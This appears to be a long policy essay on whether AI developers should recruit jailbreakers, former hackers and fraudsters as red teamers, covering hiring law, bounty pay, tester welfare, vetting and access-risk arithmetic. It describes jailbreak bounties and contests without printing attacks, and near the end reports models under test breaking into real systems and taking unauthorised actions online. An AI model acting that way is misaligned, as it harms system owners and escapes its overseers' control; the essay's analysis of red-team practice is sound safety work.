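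In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues wrote that one flaw often affects several companies' models. They proposed a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. Amazon's finding shows why sharing reports could help, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce its results. But the government restricted only Anthropic's models. An official told Axios that other models fell short of the level that made Mythos a security threat.

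Rules meant to contain dangerous knowledge can also restrict the people who report it. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added limits on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they covered reporting flaws to the companies that needed to fix them. Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, recalled that winning exemptions for defensive work took years of negotiation.

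Recruitment and safe harbour affect different people. Someone who reports flaws for money may prefer a bounty to posting on a forum, and someone who fears a ban may come forward once the company promises not to impose one. Neither offer is likely to change what Pliny does, because Pliny publishes on principle and has already turned down Anthropic's money. A company could still pay BT6 for a private test, but it should assume anything the contract doesn't cover may be posted on X.

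## Fairness, incentives and harm to the testers

Marcus Ranum would oppose hiring a former offender even if the company were satisfied that the person was skilled, honest and discreet. He worried about the effect on people the company never meets, such as a teenager who reads about the job and decides to copy the crime. Supporters of hiring also make moral arguments, mostly about what society owes someone who has served a sentence. Participants in the old debate about hackers said much less about how employers should treat the people they recruit.

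### Whether the jobs tempt others into crime

For the fear that Ranum shared with Eugene Spafford to come true, would-be offenders must know that such jobs exist and want one. They must also believe that an offence would improve their chances more than anything legal they could do instead:

pull towards crime = (chance of the job after an offence − chance by the best legal route) × value of the job

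Suppose a teenager values a security job at $100,000 and thinks a break-in would give them a 12% chance of getting one, against 10% for entering competitions. The break-in is then worth $2,000 more to them than competing, before they consider the risk of prison. If employers start interviewing competition winners and this raises the chance from competing to 12%, that advantage disappears, even if the same employers keep hiring offenders.

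Research on young hackers suggests that few of them start with a job in mind. The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) describes a common route into cybercrime through online gaming. An opponent pays a service to knock a player offline by flooding their connection with traffic, and the player then tries the same service for revenge. Some of these players don't know it is illegal. The agency also found that many young people interested in hacking didn't know they could use their skills in legitimate security work, so any of them who commit crimes can't be doing it to get a security job.

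The agency's 2017 report, which Out-Law News quoted, concluded that money was not the main motive for most British offenders. They wanted to complete a challenge and prove themselves to their peers, and they thought the risk was low. Leukfeldt and colleagues heard something similar from 22 criminal hackers in Britain and the Netherlands, 15 of whom the police had caught. They began out of curiosity, and some later hacked for reputation or material gain. *Pathways to Criminal Hacking* (2024) is based on interviews with ten current and former offenders, whose reasons for continuing included feeling elite and having control over a machine.

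None of these studies tested whether news of a hacker's new job leads to more break-ins. They also rely heavily on people explaining their own teenage motives, and few people would volunteer that they broke the law to impress an employer. But they do show a weakness in the reassuring view, because if young hackers care about status, a famous company can appeal to that motive by celebrating a notorious recruit, whatever it pays. An employer that otherwise accepts the case for hiring offenders could reduce this effect by keeping their crimes out of its marketing.

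Advertising legal careers may do more good than refusing to hire offenders. The National Crime Agency expected that telling young people about ethical hacking would have "a strong deterrent effect", but it hadn't measured this. In *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking*, Noordegraaf and Weulen Kranenbarg interviewed 15 people who had begun reporting flaws before they were 18, and recognition from the systems' owners was important to them. A polite reply to a 15-year-old's report might therefore influence that person more than the company's policy on criminal records does.

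Ranum's argument is stronger for independent jailbreakers. Jailbreaking a public model rarely risks prison, any employer can see the results, and Anthropic has invited people to a bounty because they had shown skill at it. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that posting jailbreaks is a good way to get noticed. Each imitator usually does much less harm than a break-in would, but there may be many more imitators.

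A developer could remove most of that incentive by announcing that, when hiring, it will ignore any unauthorised jailbreak made after a certain date and will judge skill shown after that date only by contests, bounties and supervised trials. It could still recruit people for their earlier work. The promise works only if people believe it, and they will stop believing it the first time the developer makes an exception for a brilliant candidate.

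Spafford also complained on behalf of applicants who had followed the rules. They may be less skilled partly because they refused to practise on systems they had no permission to attack, and hiring the best performer would then reward the other candidate for practising without permission. One remedy is to give both candidates a few paid weeks of work on the same model before comparing them. If the rule-breaker is still much better, the honest applicant has a weaker complaint, because the job went to someone more able. If the two are about equal, the employer can choose the honest one without giving up skill.

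### Exclusion as a second punishment

A court decides how long an offender's punishment should last. If every employer then refuses to hire that person, the punishment may in effect continue long after the sentence ends, and nobody will have considered whether that is proportionate. Work also gives former offenders an income and, often, a reason to stay out of trouble.

Some evidence suggests that learning skills helps prevent reoffending. Justice Data Lab's *Open University report (2nd analysis)* compared 4,286 men who studied for degrees while in prison in England and Wales with men who did not. The students were less likely to reoffend within a year. But men who sign up for a degree in prison may already be more determined to change, which is hard to correct for. Most of the students also had not committed computer crimes.

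However, a single refusal to hire someone is not a punishment. An employer that declines to give a convicted fraudster a model without safeguards is choosing whom to trust with something dangerous, and no applicant has a right to that job. The argument from rehabilitation supports letting former offenders work somewhere in security much more strongly than it supports hiring them for a particular AI red team. It also barely applies to people who were never caught, since they have served no sentence.

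The law in both the United States and Britain leans towards limited exclusions that depend on the job. Under the federal Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act of 2019, government agencies and their contractors generally can't ask about an applicant's criminal history before making a conditional offer. The Act makes exceptions for posts that involve classified information or national security, which could include some government AI testing.

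California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, applies a similar rule to private employers with five or more staff. An employer that wants to withdraw an offer because of a conviction must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. It must then tell the applicant and allow time for a reply. This is close to the case-by-case judgement that Bruce Schneier recommended. A company can still reject someone with a recent conviction for stealing a client's data, but it would struggle to justify rejecting someone for a drink-driving offence from ten years ago.

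Banks face a stricter rule under Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which stops insured banks from employing people with convictions for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering unless the regulator consents. Congress relaxed this rule in the Fair Hiring in Banking Act of 2022. Many offences no longer count once seven years have passed since the crime, or five since the person's release from prison, and the wait is shorter for people who offended at 21 or younger. Certain financial crimes still carry a ban of at least ten years unless a court lifts it.

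AI developers could model their own exclusions on the banking rule, which bars people for crimes related to what they could steal on the job and, for most people, eventually expires. A developer could keep people with recent convictions for data theft away from unguarded models but still let them test a public chatbot.

Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a set time, and job applicants then don't normally have to mention them. In England and Wales, a prison sentence of more than one year and up to four years becomes spent four years after it ends. If a court sentences a 20-year-old to 18 months in prison for hacking, the conviction is spent five and a half years after sentencing. The wait after the sentence ends is two years instead of four for someone convicted before turning 18. Employers generally can't lawfully reject a person for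 a spent conviction, but there are exceptions, including national security vetting.

These laws mainly protect job applicants. Participants in a bounty or public contest usually aren't employees, so a company that uses contests to avoid hiring former offenders may also avoid the legal duties it would have when considering them for a job.

### Hack_Right and Cyber Choices

Two European schemes try to steer young hackers away from crime before a long criminal record shuts them out of lawful work. One is Hack_Right, which the Dutch police and prosecutors created for first-time offenders. *Dutch police send young hackers to intern at IT companies* (NL Times, 2018) reports that 11 people aged between 12 and 23 went to companies that year as part of their punishment, while police were arresting about 70 young people a year for cybercrime. Participants learn about ethical hacking, complete technical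 assignments and reflect on what they did.

The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* describes an evaluation of the first 14 placements, based on 28 interviews. The people running the placements were generally satisfied, but the participants were more critical. Activities also varied between participants, which makes it hard to say what the scheme consists of. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers* (2023), a journal article on the evaluation, concluded that Hack_Right needed a stronger theoretical basis and more consistent delivery. The evaluation examined the scheme's design and operation, so it did not estimate how many people the scheme kept out of crime.

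Britain's Cyber Choices programme is larger. Schools, police and others refer people to it, and officers offer them advice on the law, training and legal ways to use their skills. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) checked police records for 1,041 people referred between 2017 and 2025. Only six (0.58%) had a proven computer misuse offence after their referral, and 144 had a proven offence of any kind.

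The agency compared the first figure, 0.58%, with a benchmark of 1.14% and described it as about half. But the 0.58% counts only proven offences, while the benchmark comes from a survey in which British teenagers reported their own hacking, including hacking the police never heard about. That difference makes the 0.58% look lower by comparison. The agency reasonably called the benchmark conservative because the survey covered ordinary teenagers and not people already in trouble, which makes the 0.58% look higher by comparison. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

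There was also no comparison group. Many of the people referred had done little that was serious, and some would have stopped anyway. Follow-up ranged from a few months to several years. The low figure is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether Cyber Choices was the cause.

The type of earlier offence is relevant to recruiting. Of the 15 participants who had previously committed fraud by making a false representation for gain, 40% later committed another proven offence of some kind, compared with 13.4% of the other participants. Fifteen people are too few for a reliable rate, but the agency thought the result fitted its officers' experience that people who hack for money need different treatment from people who hack out of curiosity.

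A company could host a placement like this on a public model, with a supervisor and a fixed end date. This would help a young person, and the company would have little to lose if its judgement was wrong. Employers can't learn from either scheme how its graduates would behave with access to something worth stealing.

### What victims are owed

The Dutch police told NL Times that young hackers often don't realise how much a company must spend after a break-in, for example on informing all its customers. Those customers are also victims, who may worry for months about what a stranger will do with their data. It can hurt them to see the intruder presented as a star.

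Victims have a strong claim to repayment and to honesty about what happened. A well-paid job can help an offender repay them, since an unemployed offender repays very little. An employer can help keep the account honest by refusing to retell the crime as an adventure. The case for letting victims veto the job is weaker, because a veto would make an offender's future depend on whether their victims happened to be forgiving, and some offenders have thousands of victims who would disagree with one another.

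It matters whether the offender harmed the employer or someone else. A company can forgive damage to itself, and OpenAI did something like this with Hacktron's team, which had broken its bounty rules. But a company can't forgive on other people's behalf. If a group used its image generator to make sexual pictures of real women, as Microsoft alleges Storm-2139 did, a settlement between the company and the group would not remove the women's grievance.

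Hiring one's own attacker also creates the worst incentive, because it teaches people that attacking a company can lead to a job there. Hiring someone who attacked a different company teaches them only that offenders can find work. A company that wants to employ its own attacker would be wise to wait until the case is over and the offender has repaid the losses, because an earlier offer can look like a ransom.

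### Breaking terms of service and committing fraud

A fraudster lies to someone who relies on the lie and loses money. A jailbreak may also involve a false story, but a person who tries one in their own account usually takes nothing from anyone. They break the company's terms of service, which most customers never read. If the model answers a question about lock-picking and the user does nothing with the answer, it is hard to name a victim.

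American law has moved towards treating the two differently. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not broken the main federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. The majority worried that a broader reading would make it a crime to break everyday rules about computer use. The following year, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under that law over good-faith security research or mere breaches of a website's terms. Neither decision makes jailbreaking lawful in every case, and other laws may apply to what a jailbreaker does next.

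The distinction weakens when other people are involved. Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to strangers whose plans the publisher can't know. Using a stolen account to avoid a ban harms the account's owner, and selling access to a jailbroken model on that account is close to ordinary fraud. An employer should therefore ask an independent jailbreaker what they did with the results and whose account they used, which matters much more than how many terms they broke.

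A manager could still worry that an applicant who has publicly ignored an AI company's terms of use will also ignore a confidentiality agreement, since both are contracts. Plenty of people ignore terms they clicked past without negotiation or payment, but keep a specific promise they signed in exchange for money. Nobody has measured how often this is true of jailbreakers.

### Pay that depends on success

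In Anthropic's public test of its filters, four entrants shared $55,000, and more than 330 people received nothing. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, so the prize money comes to about $15 an hour. The earlier invitation-only bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, plausibly between $13 and $30. A professional penetration tester costs about $60 an hour, according to the study that compared such testers with AI agents.

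These averages make the arrangement look better than it was, because almost nobody earned the average. On the other hand, participants chose to enter, many enjoyed the puzzle, and some were beginners whom no company would have paid $60 an hour. Contests also let a lawyer in Melbourne compete without the CV that a consultancy would require. Someone who spends an evening on a contest for fun has no reason to complain if they win nothing.

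The complaint is stronger when a company relies on the unsuccessful work, since a failed attack is useful evidence that a defence holds. Sharma and colleagues presented the prototype filters as robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming, and most of those hours came from people whose attacks failed. HackerOne said the public challenge helped Anthropic validate its filters as well as strengthen them. The developer therefore benefits from serious attempts that fail, but doesn't pay for them.

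A fairer scheme for invited testers would combine a modest fee for documented effort with a bonus for success:

expected pay = fee + (chance of success × bonus)

A tester who gets a $300 fee for ten hours and a 1% chance of a $20,000 bonus will earn at least $300, and $500 on average. A bounty without the fee averages $200 and usually pays nothing. The fee costs the developer more and might attract people who do as little as they can, so it suits an invited group better than an open contest. The fee also gives testers a reason to write up failed attacks, which a pure bounty discourages.

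### Pliny's refusal and the claim on the data

Pliny objected to the terms of Anthropic's public challenge as well as to its philosophy. A fault in the challenge's web page forced Pliny to restart. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* confirms that the fault had let several testers through levels they had not beaten, so Anthropic had good reason not to count that progress. Pliny and John V also complained that the automatic judge failed and that Anthropic moved the goalposts, according to Latent Space's notes. Testers who earn no wage depend completely on the grading, so even an honest mistake in it can cost them everything they hoped to earn.

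Pliny's main demand, that Anthropic publish the attacks it was collecting, has a reasonable basis. Volunteers produced the material, researchers elsewhere could learn from it, and a developer that keeps it private gains an advantage over smaller competitors. But the challenge was about chemical weapons, and attacks that beat a strong model often work on weaker ones, as the prompt-injection contest showed. Anthropic could fix its own filters before publishing the whole collection, but it couldn't fix other developers' filters, so publication could have harmed people who had no say in the matter.

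Developers can share some of the data from a contest without publishing all of it. They could let participants keep copies of their own attacks and describe the general method after the flaw is fixed, credit them by name or pseudonym, and share the full collection with vetted researchers. They could also say before a contest opens what they will do with the data, so that someone with Pliny's views can decline before doing a week's work. These steps wouldn't satisfy a person who believes all such data should be open, but they would address the more modest complaint that a company shouldn't ask for free work and then decide alone who may learn from it.

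Pliny could afford to refuse, having a public following and a collective that sells testing. A less well-known tester who needs the money has less choice, and fair terms matter more to them.

### The psychological cost

To test whether a model will help a child abuser or encourage a suicidal teenager, a tester has to write the messages those people might send and then read the model's replies. Testers who are better at the job are exposed to more disturbing material.

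Content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies, face some of the same exposure as red teamers. But *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that a good red teamer also needs an "antagonistic imagination". Moderators judge cruelty that someone else produced, while red teamers have to think of it, put it into words and try again when the model refuses. People may find it harder to distance themselves from something they wrote.

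Evidence from occupations such as emergency response, journalism and police work shows that repeated exposure to traumatic material can lead to lasting mental health symptoms, changes in beliefs about the world, physical illness and substance abuse. Researchers have done little empirical work on AI red teamers, so nobody knows how many are harmed or which tasks are worst. Some tasks are presumably harmless, such as getting a chatbot to reveal who murdered a detective.

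*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats testers' unmet mental health needs as a workplace safety issue and looks for protections in four other occupations that each resemble part of red teaming. Actors take on the minds of characters they may despise, and some use a routine called de-roling to leave the character behind after a performance. A red teamer could do something similar after a session, perhaps by changing rooms and talking to a colleague about something else. Therapists spend hours on other people's distress and discuss difficult cases with a supervisor. Conflict photographers watch harm for the sake of a public good and have to live with that afterwards. Content moderators can limit their exposure by blurring images, taking breaks and moving between subjects.

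An employer can make these practices part of ordinary working conditions. It can warn applicants about what they will see, let testers refuse a subject without losing pay, limit the hours they spend on the worst material, and pay for counselling that continues after the contract ends. It can also use software to generate variations of an abusive prompt, so that people read only a sample of the results. These measures are sensible and mostly cheap, but researchers have not yet tested how well they protect red teamers.

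Volunteers and bounty participants get only the support that organisers choose to provide. Pay that depends on success also pressures them to continue, because someone who stops after nine upsetting hours may earn nothing when they might have won in the tenth. Organisers can reduce that pressure by assigning the most disturbing subjects to paid staff instead of including them in open contests.

Employers should be careful about assuming that rule-breakers are tougher than other testers. A former fraudster may find it easy to imagine a scam but still be harmed by spending months rehearsing an old way of life. A jailbreaker who works alone under a pseudonym may have no colleagues to notice a change in mood. A confidentiality agreement can leave any tester afraid to describe the work to a doctor or therapist, unless the company includes an exception allowing it.

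## Vetting, contracts and access limits that could contain the risk

A developer that wants a rule-breaker's findings can investigate the person, bind them with a contract, or limit what they can access. Supporters of limited access believe that the right limits make a recruit's past matter much less. The main AI bounties already work partly this way. Their published rules cover applicants' experience but don't mention criminal records, and most participants never see anything as valuable as a model without safeguards.

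### What the current programmes ask and offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both run private bounties for universal jailbreaks that get models to answer dangerous questions about biology. Gray Swan's public Arena is open to far more people.

| | Anthropic's model safety bounty | OpenAI's bio bounty | Gray Swan's public Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Up to $35,000 per universal jailbreak | $50,000 per universal jailbreak, with smaller awards for partial success | $300,000 in total for the October 2026 contest |
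| Entry | Application and confidentiality agreement | Application and confidentiality agreement | Open to the public |
| What testers attack | The newest public model and its filters, through free test access | GPT-5.6, from late July 2026 | Models with their safeguards on, in simulated environments |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised their rewards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in a round that lasted about a week in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its maximum had reached $35,000 by May 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic announced a separate programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The same month, OpenAI made a temporary bounty permanent and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

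A participant who broke Anthropic's confidentiality agreement could reveal the test questions, details of the filters or the names of other participants. They would have no unguarded model to leak, though participants who test unreleased filters could reveal more.

Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, while Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever they submit. Someone with Pliny's views on open data would probably refuse to sign. The agreement therefore keeps out many of the people most likely to publish, without Anthropic having to ask about their past.

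Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers. These sometimes use unguarded models, Kahn reported, and the company admits only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals models with fewer safeguards. On 6 October 2026 it replaced the programme's single level of access with three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the Defense tier, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the Red Team tier, which adds authorised attacks on computer systems. Anthropic and the US government together vet each member of the top tier, which covers testing of systems such as power grids, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful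 AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

Members of this programme mostly use Claude to test other systems, but the tiers show whom Anthropic trusts with fewer safeguards. An independent jailbreaker can't join the Red Team tier on their own. They might still get access by working for a member organisation, in which case Anthropic would rely partly on that organisation's judgement about whom to hire.

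### Checks on the person

An identity check ties an account to a real person. OpenAI's Daybreak programme requires individuals to show government ID, pass the "know your customer" checks that banks use, and let OpenAI consider signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in.

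These checks make it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under another name. They also make a confidentiality agreement easier to enforce, because the company knows whom to sue. But the Akhter brothers and Angelo Martino betrayed their employers under their own names, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has also found a technical fault in its verification, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It tells organisations on its application form that the information it collects about members is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

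A criminal-record check would have flagged the Akhters if Opexus had looked back far enough. It would have missed Martino, who hadn't been caught yet, and it turns up nothing on most independent jailbreakers. The check is most useful when a past offence resembles what the person could do in the new job.

References can show how someone behaved when they had real access. A client who received honest reports from a tester for two years knows more about that person's conduct than a leaderboard can reveal. However, candidates choose their own referees, and a company that let a thief resign quietly may not want to admit it. Referees can also be deceived. The Secret Service agent who worked with Albert Gonzalez could have sincerely recommended him while Gonzalez was stealing from retailers.

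### How the European Union regulates people who test banks

Some large financial firms in the European Union must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Under Article 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), they may use only testers "of the highest suitability and reputability" who have proven expertise. The testers must hold accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct, and they must have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. They also need an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage risks, including how they protect the firm's confidential information. The article doesn't mention criminal records, so firms and regulators have to decide what makes a tester reputable.

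The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets more detailed requirements for external testers, who must supply CVs and at least five references from earlier work. Their team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire testers who don't meet all these requirements if it takes and records steps to reduce the extra risk. A bank could use this exception to hire a gifted newcomer with only two references, but Article 27 would still require an excellent reputation.

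The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) is stricter about past crimes. It calls for background checks before a testing company employs anyone, and its sample contract requires the company to have a process for ensuring that employees were "never involved in criminal activity relevant to" their current occupation. A hacking conviction would rule someone out however old it was, but a drink-driving conviction probably wouldn't. The condition also covers crimes that never led to a conviction, although the company would usually learn of these only if the employee admitted to them.

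The ECB says its requirements are deliberately strict, partly because inexperienced testers could damage a bank by accident. A mistake during an attack on a live payment system could affect thousands of customers, while a mistake in a chatbot contest usually wastes only some of the contestant's time. An AI developer therefore has good reason to copy these rules for testers with access to internal systems, but little reason to impose them on everyone in a public contest.

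Insurance may be the most useful idea to borrow, because an insurer that must pay for a tester's misconduct has its own reason to investigate the tester. But a payout can compensate a bank for lost business much better than it can make up for the theft of a dangerous model.

### Contracts, supervision and limits on access

A confidentiality agreement deters people who have a reputation, a career or savings to lose. The ECB's sample contract keeps the duty of confidentiality in force after the work ends. But an agreement can't remove a jailbreak from the internet, and it does little to deter people willing to accept the consequences of breaking it, like the artists who opened Sora to the public. Someone who publishes on principle might be more likely to keep an agreement that let them describe the general method once the flaw was fixed.

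Logging records who did what. In its bounty for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic requires testers to use a HackerOne email address for any accounts they create and to label their traffic with their HackerOne name. Engineers can then recognise authorised tests and trace them to a person, though a dishonest tester could omit the label. Logs are also more useful for finding a culprit than for preventing damage, as HackerOne learned when an employee stole bug reports. They also won't show that a tester memorised a technique or photographed a screen.

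Supervision can stop misconduct while it is happening. In 2000 Paul Raines, who ran electronic security at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted consultants to attack the bank's network. He insisted that the bank's IT staff sit in on every test, but the consultants refused to let anyone watch. "Even though they passed all the background checks, we said no," he told Ulfelder for *Hackers for hire* (2000).

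The consultants may have had an innocent reason, such as keeping their methods from competitors. Raines didn't need to find out, because he wasn't willing to rely on background checks alone. A supervisor can intervene when a tester starts copying files or enters a system the agreement doesn't cover. But the supervisor must understand what the tester is doing, and watching one person full-time roughly doubles the labour. Supervision also can't stop the tester from telling someone later what they remember. So it suits a few days with dangerous material better than months of routine work. Ulfelder similarly advised companies to hire hackers for small, well-defined projects and not to start with their most important systems.

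Splitting tasks prevents any one person from seeing everything. One tester could write attacks on a filter, another could grade the answers, and a staff member could run any tests that need the unguarded model. A tester who leaked would have only part of what an attacker needs. The EU's rules for testing banks separate the people who research likely threats from those who carry out the attack, though mainly to keep the research independent. Splitting tasks fails when people work together to steal, as two of DigitalMint's negotiators did. It can also reduce what a red team finds, because a tester who can't see a model's answers can't use them to improve the next attack.

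Short-lived access limits how long a person can do harm. The European Commission requires bank testers to remove any hidden way back into the system, securely delete the passwords they obtained, and use tools that shut down after a set date. The ECB recommends choosing a new testing company each time to get fresh ideas, which also limits how much any one company learns about a bank. AI developers can set a tester's access to expire when an exercise ends and restrict where the tester works. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, for example, works only from internet addresses the company has approved. These measures would help against a former tester who tries to get back in, as the Akhters did after Opexus fired them, but they do much less against someone who copies everything on the first day.

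Withholding models without safeguards removes one of the most serious risks, because testers can't leak or misuse a model they don't have. But some tests need such a model. For those, the developer can reduce the danger by giving testers access through a connection that the developer can switch off, instead of giving them a copy.

A model running without safeguards can cause harm even when every tester is honest. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards broke into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because another organisation's test environment had the wrong settings. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it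 internet access.

No background check would have prevented these incidents. Whoever runs the test has to isolate the model and watch what it does. Gray Swan attacks its own simulated environments to see whether an AI agent could escape, and it monitors the agents during tests. In the public Arena, a person must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

### When wider access is worth the risk

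A calculation like the earlier one comparing two candidates for a job can help a developer decide how much access to give one person.

In a hypothetical case, preventing a serious flaw is worth $5 million to a developer. A tester who sees only the public model has a 5% chance of finding it. Access to internal systems and a model without safeguards raises that chance to 8%, but it also raises the cost of a betrayal from $100,000 to $50 million.

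break-even chance of betrayal = (rise in chance of finding the flaw × value of preventing it) ÷ rise in cost of betrayal

The wider access is worth 0.03 × $5 million, or $150,000, which is about 0.3% of the extra $49.9 million at stake. If the chance that the tester betrays the developer is higher than that, wider access loses money on average.

| Change to the example | Value of wider access | Extra cost of a betrayal | Break-even chance |
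|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150,000 | $49.9 million | 0.30% |
| Preventing the flaw is worth $20 million | $600,000 | $49.9 million | 1.2% |
| Wider access raises the chance of finding it to 20% | $750,000 | $49.9 million | 1.5% |
| Wider access raises the chance to only 6% | $50,000 | $49.9 million | 0.10% |
| A betrayal with wider access costs $5 million | $150,000 | $4.9 million | 3.1% |
| A betrayal with wider access costs $500 million | $150,000 | $499.9 million | 0.03% |

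The calculation assumes that a tester is equally likely to betray the developer with narrow or wide access. If wide access adds temptation, as Eugene Spafford warned, the developer should use a higher probability of betrayal for testers who have it.

A recruit's past hardly matters if narrow access keeps the possible loss small. If the recruit has a 5% chance of finding a $5 million flaw, the expected benefit is $250,000, while a betrayal would cost the developer only $100,000 even if it were certain to happen. A dishonest tester might sell the flaw instead of reporting it, so the developer couldn't count on the full $250,000, but it would still lose little if it misjudged the person.

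When the work requires wide access, the developer should trust someone with a 0.1% chance of betraying it but refuse someone with a 0.5% chance. No interview or background check can measure honesty that precisely. If an employer had 200 people who each had a 0.5% chance of betraying it, it would expect one betrayal and would have great difficulty telling in advance who it would be.

Developers can get around some of this uncertainty by choosing something between the two levels. Suppose a member of staff supervises the tester, who uses the unguarded model through a connection that closes after each session. The chance of finding the flaw is 7%, the supervision costs $20,000, and a betrayal would cost $5 million. Compared with narrow access, this arrangement is worth an extra $80,000 before the risk of betrayal:

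0.02 × $5 million − $20,000 = $80,000

Supervised access is then better than narrow access as long as the chance of betrayal is below about 1.6%. Wide access is better than supervised access only if the chance is below about 0.16%. Supervision therefore lets the developer misjudge a person by a much larger margin without losing money, if it reduces the damage as much as the example assumes.

Naaman Hart suggested giving recruits more access as they earn trust. A developer can also reward a good record without giving the person anything more to steal. For example, OpenAI's bounty for software flaws now has five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

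### A contest winner, a pseudonymous jailbreaker and a former fraudster

The same invented figures can show how a developer might treat three equally skilled candidates. The table gives the average gain or loss from each kind of access, compared with letting the person attack only the public model. The chances of betrayal are guesses, because nobody has measured them.

| Candidate | Assumed chance of betrayal | Supervised access | Wide access |
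|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 0.1% | +$75,100 | +$100,100 |
| Pseudonymous jailbreaker who publishes | 5% | −$165,000 | −$2,345,000 |
| Person convicted of fraud ten years ago | 0.5% | +$55,500 | −$99,500 |

The contest winner appears to qualify for wide access, but a small error in their estimated chance of betrayal could change that. Winning shows that they can break models with permission. It is little evidence of how they would behave with valuable secrets, because public contests don't give them any. If their true chance of betrayal were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, supervised access would be better by about $20,000. If the lower figure is right, starting with supervision would cost the developer about $25,000, a modest price for seeing how the person behaves. The developer should also check their identity and speak to earlier clients.

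The pseudonymous jailbreaker is a poor candidate for confidential work, but publishing jailbreaks isn't evidence that they would steal a model. The 5% is a guess at how likely they are to reveal something they promised to keep secret. Much of what they might reveal would cost far less than the amount assumed in the table, so the losses shown are probably too large.

A developer that doesn't know who is behind the pseudonym can't check the person's record or contact former employers, and it would struggle to enforce an agreement. An outside company could confirm the person's identity and withhold the name from the developer unless the person broke the agreement. Even if the person refuses this, they can compete in a public contest under a pseudonym, and the developer can fix whatever flaws they find.

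The developer could also change what it asks the recruit to keep secret. Suppose it allows the recruit to publish a general account of each jailbreak once it has been fixed, and this cuts the chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. The developer would then gain $31,000 on average from supervised access instead of losing $165,000. Changing the contract would leave it nearly $200,000 better off without its learning anything new about the recruit.

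The developer knows what the person convicted of fraud did and can ask about it, within the limits of employment law. It matters whether they stole from an employer who trusted them or deceived strangers, whether they repaid the victims, and what they have done since. Ten years without another conviction is encouraging but, as Barry Minkow's case showed, not conclusive. The ECB's sample contract would probably keep this person off a team that attacks a bank's live systems, because fraud is so relevant to that work.

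In the table, supervision makes this person worth recruiting for work that needs an unguarded model. But they might be most useful for writing tests based on what they know about scams, and they can try those tests on the public model. If supervised access would raise their chance of finding a serious flaw only from 5% to 5.5%, it would be worth $25,000. Supervision would cost $20,000, and a 0.5% chance of a betrayal that costs an extra $4.9 million would add an expected loss of $24,500. The developer would do better to give them the public model and pay them for the tests.
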